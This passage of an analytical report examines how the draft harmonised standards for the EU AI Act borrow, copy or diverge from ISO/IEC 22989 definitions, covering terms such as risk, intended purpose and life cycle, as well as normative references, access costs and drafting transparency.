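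This reply settles which definition prevails in court, but it does little to help companies that apply the standard. A company that works from the ISO definition may learn of its mistake only after an authority investigates or someone complains. A harmonised standard therefore has to use the Act's definition of risk and base its procedures on it, because adding a sentence that gives priority to the law would leave the procedures unchanged.

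The reply's other point, that engineers need words the Act does not define, is stronger. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust, but *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act does not fully specify what robustness means. The paper argues that what a test has to cover depends on how the system is used. For the ranking system, one test might be whether an applicant's position changes when the same CV arrives in a different layout. A shared vocabulary helps people start discussing what to test, but standards for particular uses have to specify what each test must cover.

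### Attempts to map the two vocabularies

Researchers have tried to connect the two sets of terms in a form that software can search. *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis, 2024) breaks the draft Act's rules for providers of high-risk systems into 118 requirements and links them to the 46 terms that the draft defined. It also lists 23 expressions that the requirements used without a matching definition, including "risk", "residual risk" and "human oversight". Hernandez and colleagues warn that gaps like these could make claims of compliance inconsistent from one company to the next.

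The count overstates the gaps somewhat, because "placing on the market" and "putting into service" appear in both lists. The final Act also closed the most important gap by defining risk. Hernandez and colleagues analysed the terms in ISO/IEC 22989 too, but they present a method and two demonstrations based on the draft Act and do not tally where the two vocabularies agree. Their work is stronger evidence that the Act needs outside definitions than that the ISO definitions fit.

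*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), a later paper, draws on both vocabularies for a set of linked concepts that record how a system is used and what could go wrong. Five of the concepts come from the Act, including AI system, provider and deployer. Three come from ISO/IEC 22989: AI component, stakeholder and AI developer. "AI user" and "AI model" come from another ISO/IEC document, a report on trustworthiness. This division is sensible, because the Act's terms determine who has legal duties and the ISO terms cover what the Act leaves undefined. They provide a name, for example, for the contractor in the ranking example, who has no defined role under the Act.

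*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) makes a similar division by matching standards to the steps of a legal assessment. It lists ISO/IEC 22989 for the first step, in which the company describes the system and its intended purpose. A later step determines whether the system is high-risk. The study stresses that this classification depends on Article 6 of the Act and that no ISO/IEC or harmonised standard can settle it.

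Neither vocabulary lists the harms to look for. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written for people who audit AI systems, notes the same gap in ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an impact assessment but does not list categories of risk. It concludes that evaluators need an additional vocabulary to get from an organisation's controls to something they can test. In the ranking example, a company could use every term correctly under both vocabularies and still not think to check what happens to applicants with a career break.

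## How far do the AI Act's harmonised standards rely on this vocabulary, and should they?

JTC 21 has borrowed individual definitions from ISO/IEC 22989 for the Act's standards, but not most of its vocabulary. None of the five drafts in the table cites ISO/IEC 22989 or ISO/IEC 23053 as a normative reference, so a company could follow all five without being bound by either standard as a whole.

| Draft | Date | Normative references | Terms credited to ISO/IEC 22989 |
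|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286, quality management | October 2025 | None | Inference, machine learning algorithm, machine learning model, prediction, training |
| prEN 18228, risk management | May 2026 | prEN 18229-1 | None in the first 33 definitions |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | May 2026 | EN 18286, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18228, all as drafts | None in the first three definitions |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | May 2026 | None | Inference |
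| ISO/IEC DIS 24970, logging | November 2025 | None | Model, stakeholder |

Only the quality management standard has since become final. The Commission cited it in October 2026, in a decision that Digital Policy Alert lists as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. JTC 21 revised the draft before it became final. The final scope, as given on a seller's catalogue page, adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that place high-risk AI systems on the market or put them into service. The definitions may also have changed, so a provider should take them from the published standard, not the draft.

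The list of borrowed terms may also be incomplete for some of the other drafts. The definitions in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) fill about 15 pages, and the public sample stops halfway through them, just after the start of the terms on AI systems. Any terms borrowed from ISO/IEC 22989 would most likely come after that point. The sample of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the logging draft, ends after "provider", "deployer" and "life cycle". But both samples include the complete list of normative references, and neither list includes ISO/IEC 22989.

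### Where the definitions come from

CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft on quality management has 55 definitions, nearly all with a source note. Sixteen come from the wording that ISO and IEC use in all their management system standards, for terms such as "audit" and "competence". Eight come from the AI Act, seven from the draft on risk management and five from ISO/IEC 22989. In total, 32 of the 55 come from international documents, so the draft relies heavily on ISO and IEC but only slightly on their AI vocabulary.

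For most terms that the Act defines, the drafters used the Act's definitions. "AI system", "provider" and "deployer" come from Article 3, with small grammatical changes, but the drafters took "risk" from the risk management draft, in wording close to the Act's. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, uses the Act's definitions of training, validation and testing data, although ISO/IEC 22989 also defines all three. ISO/IEC 22989 supplies technical terms that the Act uses or implies without defining, such as "inference".

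The source notes in the draft of EN 18286 understate the influence of ISO/IEC 22989 in two places. First, several clause titles match the life-cycle stages of ISO/IEC 22989: "Inception, design and development", "Verification and validation", and "Deployment, operation and monitoring". The definition of "life cycle" comes from a systems engineering standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, but the drafters changed its first stage from "conception" to "inception", the name in ISO/IEC 22989. Second, an annex on consulting the public refers to "AI subjects", the ISO/IEC 22989 name for people a system affects, although the draft doesn't define that term and has its own, "affected person".

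ISO/IEC 23053 has left less of a trace. The bibliography of the same draft has 21 entries, including ISO/IEC 22989 but not ISO/IEC 23053.

### Why the drafters copied instead of citing

International standards on AI often cite ISO/IEC 22989. DIS 24029-3, a draft ISO/IEC standard on the robustness of neural networks, lists the 2022 editions of ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053 as normative references and uses their terms. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, also lists ISO/IEC 22989 as a normative reference, so at least one European standard formally depends on the vocabulary, although it is not a harmonised standard.

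A harmonised standard that did the same would import more than 100 concepts, including ISO's definitions of risk and of an AI system, which conflict with the Act's. Its drafters would have to list the exceptions. Copying five entries avoids this, but it also changes what the copied words refer to. ISO/IEC 22989 defines a prediction as the primary output of an AI system, in ISO's sense of the term. The draft of EN 18286 keeps that definition but links "AI system" to the Act's definition.

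In its 2025 request, the European Commission asked for common terms, based on international ones as far as the Act allows, and for few chains of references. This is another reason to copy definitions into the standard itself, which also makes the standard easier for the Commission to assess.

If EN 18286 cited ISO/IEC 22989 without a date, the planned amendment on generative AI would become part of a harmonised standard as soon as it was published, before the Commission had assessed the amendment's 17 new entries. A dated reference, which covers only the edition named, would prevent this, but it would keep the 2022 wording until JTC 21 revised EN 18286.

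The normative references that JTC 21 did include show how quickly such references can become outdated. The risk management draft and prEN 18229-1 cite each other. The risk management draft gives the title of prEN 18229-1 as "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but by May 2026, when both drafts went out for comment, prEN 18229-1 covered only logging. Transparency had moved to part 2, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists human oversight as part 3. A provider that followed the reference for help with human oversight would not find it there. JTC 21 can correct this before the final vote because it controls both drafts, but it has much less control over a text from SC 42.

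### What copying costs

Definitions can diverge when each group of drafters copies or writes its own. The drafts give inconsistent definitions of at least five terms that a provider would need.

| Term | In one draft | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Life cycle | Begins at inception (prEN 18286, prEN 18229-1) | Begins at conception (prEN 18228) |
| Intended purpose | The use intended by "the organization" (prEN 18286) | The use intended by the provider (prEN 18228) |
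| Fundamental rights | Rights of every human being (prEN 18286) | Rights of everyone within the EU (prEN 18282) |
| Model | A mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction (prEN 18286, "machine learning model") | Any logical representation of, for example, a process or data (DIS 24970) |
| Subject | Someone whom the system may harm (prEN 18286, "AI subject") | Someone who takes part in a real-world test (prEN 18228) |

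The difference in the definitions of life cycle probably does little harm. Both words mean the beginning, and a provider that starts managing risk when it first considers a product satisfies either definition. The difference arose because the risk standard copies its definition unchanged from the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, while the other two standards copy theirs from the 2023 edition but replace the word.

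The difference on intended purpose could matter more. The Act has the provider set a system's intended purpose, because that purpose helps determine whether the system is high-risk. The draft of EN 18286 replaces "provider" with "organization", which it defines as any person or group with its own functions and objectives. In the applicant-ranking example, the software company might sell its product for ranking office staff, and an employer might then use it to choose bus drivers. Under a literal reading of the draft, the employer could claim to have set the intended purpose. An auditor would probably reject this claim, since the draft's definition of intended purpose also refers to the instructions for use and sales materials, which come from the software company. But the source note mentions only that the drafters removed the word "a" from the Act's text, so a reader who trusts it will not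 know about the change of wording.

The two drafts describe fundamental rights differently. The quality management draft clearly covers an applicant in Morocco who applies for a job in Spain, whereas the cybersecurity draft refers to rights "that apply to everyone within the EU", which may not include her. According to a note in the cybersecurity draft, the AI Act defines fundamental rights, but Article 3 has no such definition.

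A borrowed definition can also conflict with the text around it. The Act lists predictions and content as separate kinds of output, and the draft of EN 18286 repeats that list in its definition of an AI system. However, the same clause of the draft borrows a definition of "prediction" from ISO/IEC 22989 that includes synthetic images. This conflict does not affect software that ranks applicants, but the provider of an image generator would face two meanings of "prediction".

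Copied definitions also go out of date, because they do not change when their source does. ISO issued a corrected version of ISO/IEC 22989 in December 2025, two months after the quality management draft. Some of that draft's cross-references are already wrong. It cites entry 3.19 of the risk management draft for its definition of risk, but by May 2026 that entry had become 3.6.5. In its own definition of intended purpose, the number after "organization" leads to the entry for "procedure". Such errors are normal in a draft and easy to fix, but someone has to check every copy.

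### What a report on key terms can repair

JTC 21 plans to address this with TR 18347, the technical report on key terms for the Act's standards. A technical report contains no requirements, but this one could set the competing definitions side by side, show which ones come from the Act, and recommend one wording for each term. This would help translators as well as drafters, since every member country may publish the standards in its own language.

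TR 18347 cannot change a definition in a harmonised standard. If it defined intended purpose as set by the provider and the definition in EN 18286 still referred to "the organization", a company following EN 18286 would have to use that standard's definition. To correct it, JTC 21 would need to amend EN 18286, and the Commission would need to assess and cite the new version. Standards still in draft are much easier to correct, so the report would be most useful if published before their final votes.

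Meanwhile, new drafts keep adding glossaries. The scope of the transparency draft includes "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", and StandICT.eu gives the same wording for part 4, on accuracy. Each part of the framework could therefore define a common term in its own way.

### Who writes the definitions

JTC 21 could avoid some of this by giving ISO/IEC 22989 a larger role, but critics of international standards can object that Europe would be letting SC 42 decide part of what its law means. SC 42 is an international committee with its secretariat at ANSI, the American standards institute. Its members have no duty to write definitions that suit the AI Act or protect job applicants in Europe.

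JTC 21 has a somewhat better claim to speak for the people the Act protects. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, 17 organisations have partner or liaison status there and can comment on drafts. They include the European Trade Union Confederation, Equinet, which is the network of equality bodies, and ANEC, which represents consumers. ANEC reports in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But only the national standards bodies have a formal vote. They also send experts to ISO, and seven of them are from outside the EU.

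The objection is persuasive only for some terms. Whoever defines "risk" decides whose losses count, so that definition should come from the legislature. Defining a machine learning algorithm involves no such choice, and a trade union would have little reason to dispute the definition. JTC 21's drafts mostly divide the terms this way already.

Limiting reliance on ISO/IEC 22989 does not keep out ISO's focus on organisations either. The cybersecurity draft takes its definition of risk from the Act but adds a separate one for "cybersecurity risk". A note to that entry, based on the information security vocabulary ISO/IEC 27000, describes threats that "cause harm to an organization". Harm to the ranking company is a natural concern if its systems are breached, but the applicants whose CVs leak have more to lose. The draft's introduction does mention harm to safety, health and fundamental rights,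 so a careful provider would consider those harms too.

### Who pays to read them

People should be able to read the law without paying, and the Court of Justice has applied this principle to harmonised standards. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for four standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Court ruled in March 2024 (case C-588/21 P) that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing these four. ISO and IEC, which sell their standards, then brought a case against the Commission (T-631/24) over access to harmonised standards based on their texts.

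A normative reference could widen this dispute, because a reader would need the cited standard to understand the harmonised one. That is a good reason not to cite ISO/IEC 23053, which ISO sells, but it doesn't apply to ISO/IEC 22989, which anyone can read for free in ISO's edition. The European drafts currently cost more. DIN (2026) sells the draft of EN 18286 from 149.80 euros and the logging draft from 90.50 euros, so a small company would pay about 240 euros for two texts that were still open to change. The Greek standards body put the full draft of EN 18286 online, but a company would have to know to look there. Copying a definition from ISO/IEC 22989 into EN 18286 therefore takes it from a free document and puts it in one that companies normally buy.

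### Who can watch the drafting

The public cannot easily challenge a committee's wording without seeing how the committee reached it. This is a fair criticism of SC 42, but it also applies to JTC 21. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) directs the request at the Commission's oversight of the European organisations that write harmonised standards. Moving a definition from ISO to JTC 21 therefore does not open its drafting to the public, though it does give the Commission more influence, because the Commission requests the European text and decides whether to cite it.

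### The case for staying close to ISO

A company that sells software in both Australia and Europe benefits if its engineers can use one set of terms. Australia has adopted ISO/IEC 22989 word for word, and companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 already use the ISO/IEC 22989 vocabulary. EN 18286 includes an annex for such companies that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A shared vocabulary also fits World Trade Organization rules, under which standards bodies should build on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate.

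A conflict with the Act's definitions is a good reason to call an international definition inappropriate. One word with two meanings is also worse for a global company than two different words, because its engineers may not notice the difference. The Act's standards should therefore not use the ISO definitions of "risk" and "AI system", but they can still use those of "model" and "training".

It also isn't a reason for JTC 21 to write new definitions of technical terms. The cybersecurity draft has its own definition of "AI model", although ISO/IEC 22989 already defined "model" and "machine learning model", and the quality management draft had borrowed the second. The new definition can include models that do not use machine learning, so the drafters may have wanted a broader term, but they could have kept the ISO entry and added a note. JTC 21 could require all its drafting groups to use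 the Act's definition where there is one, otherwise to copy ISO/IEC 22989 exactly, and to explain any change in the source note. That would give ISO/IEC 22989 a larger role than it has now without making it a normative reference.
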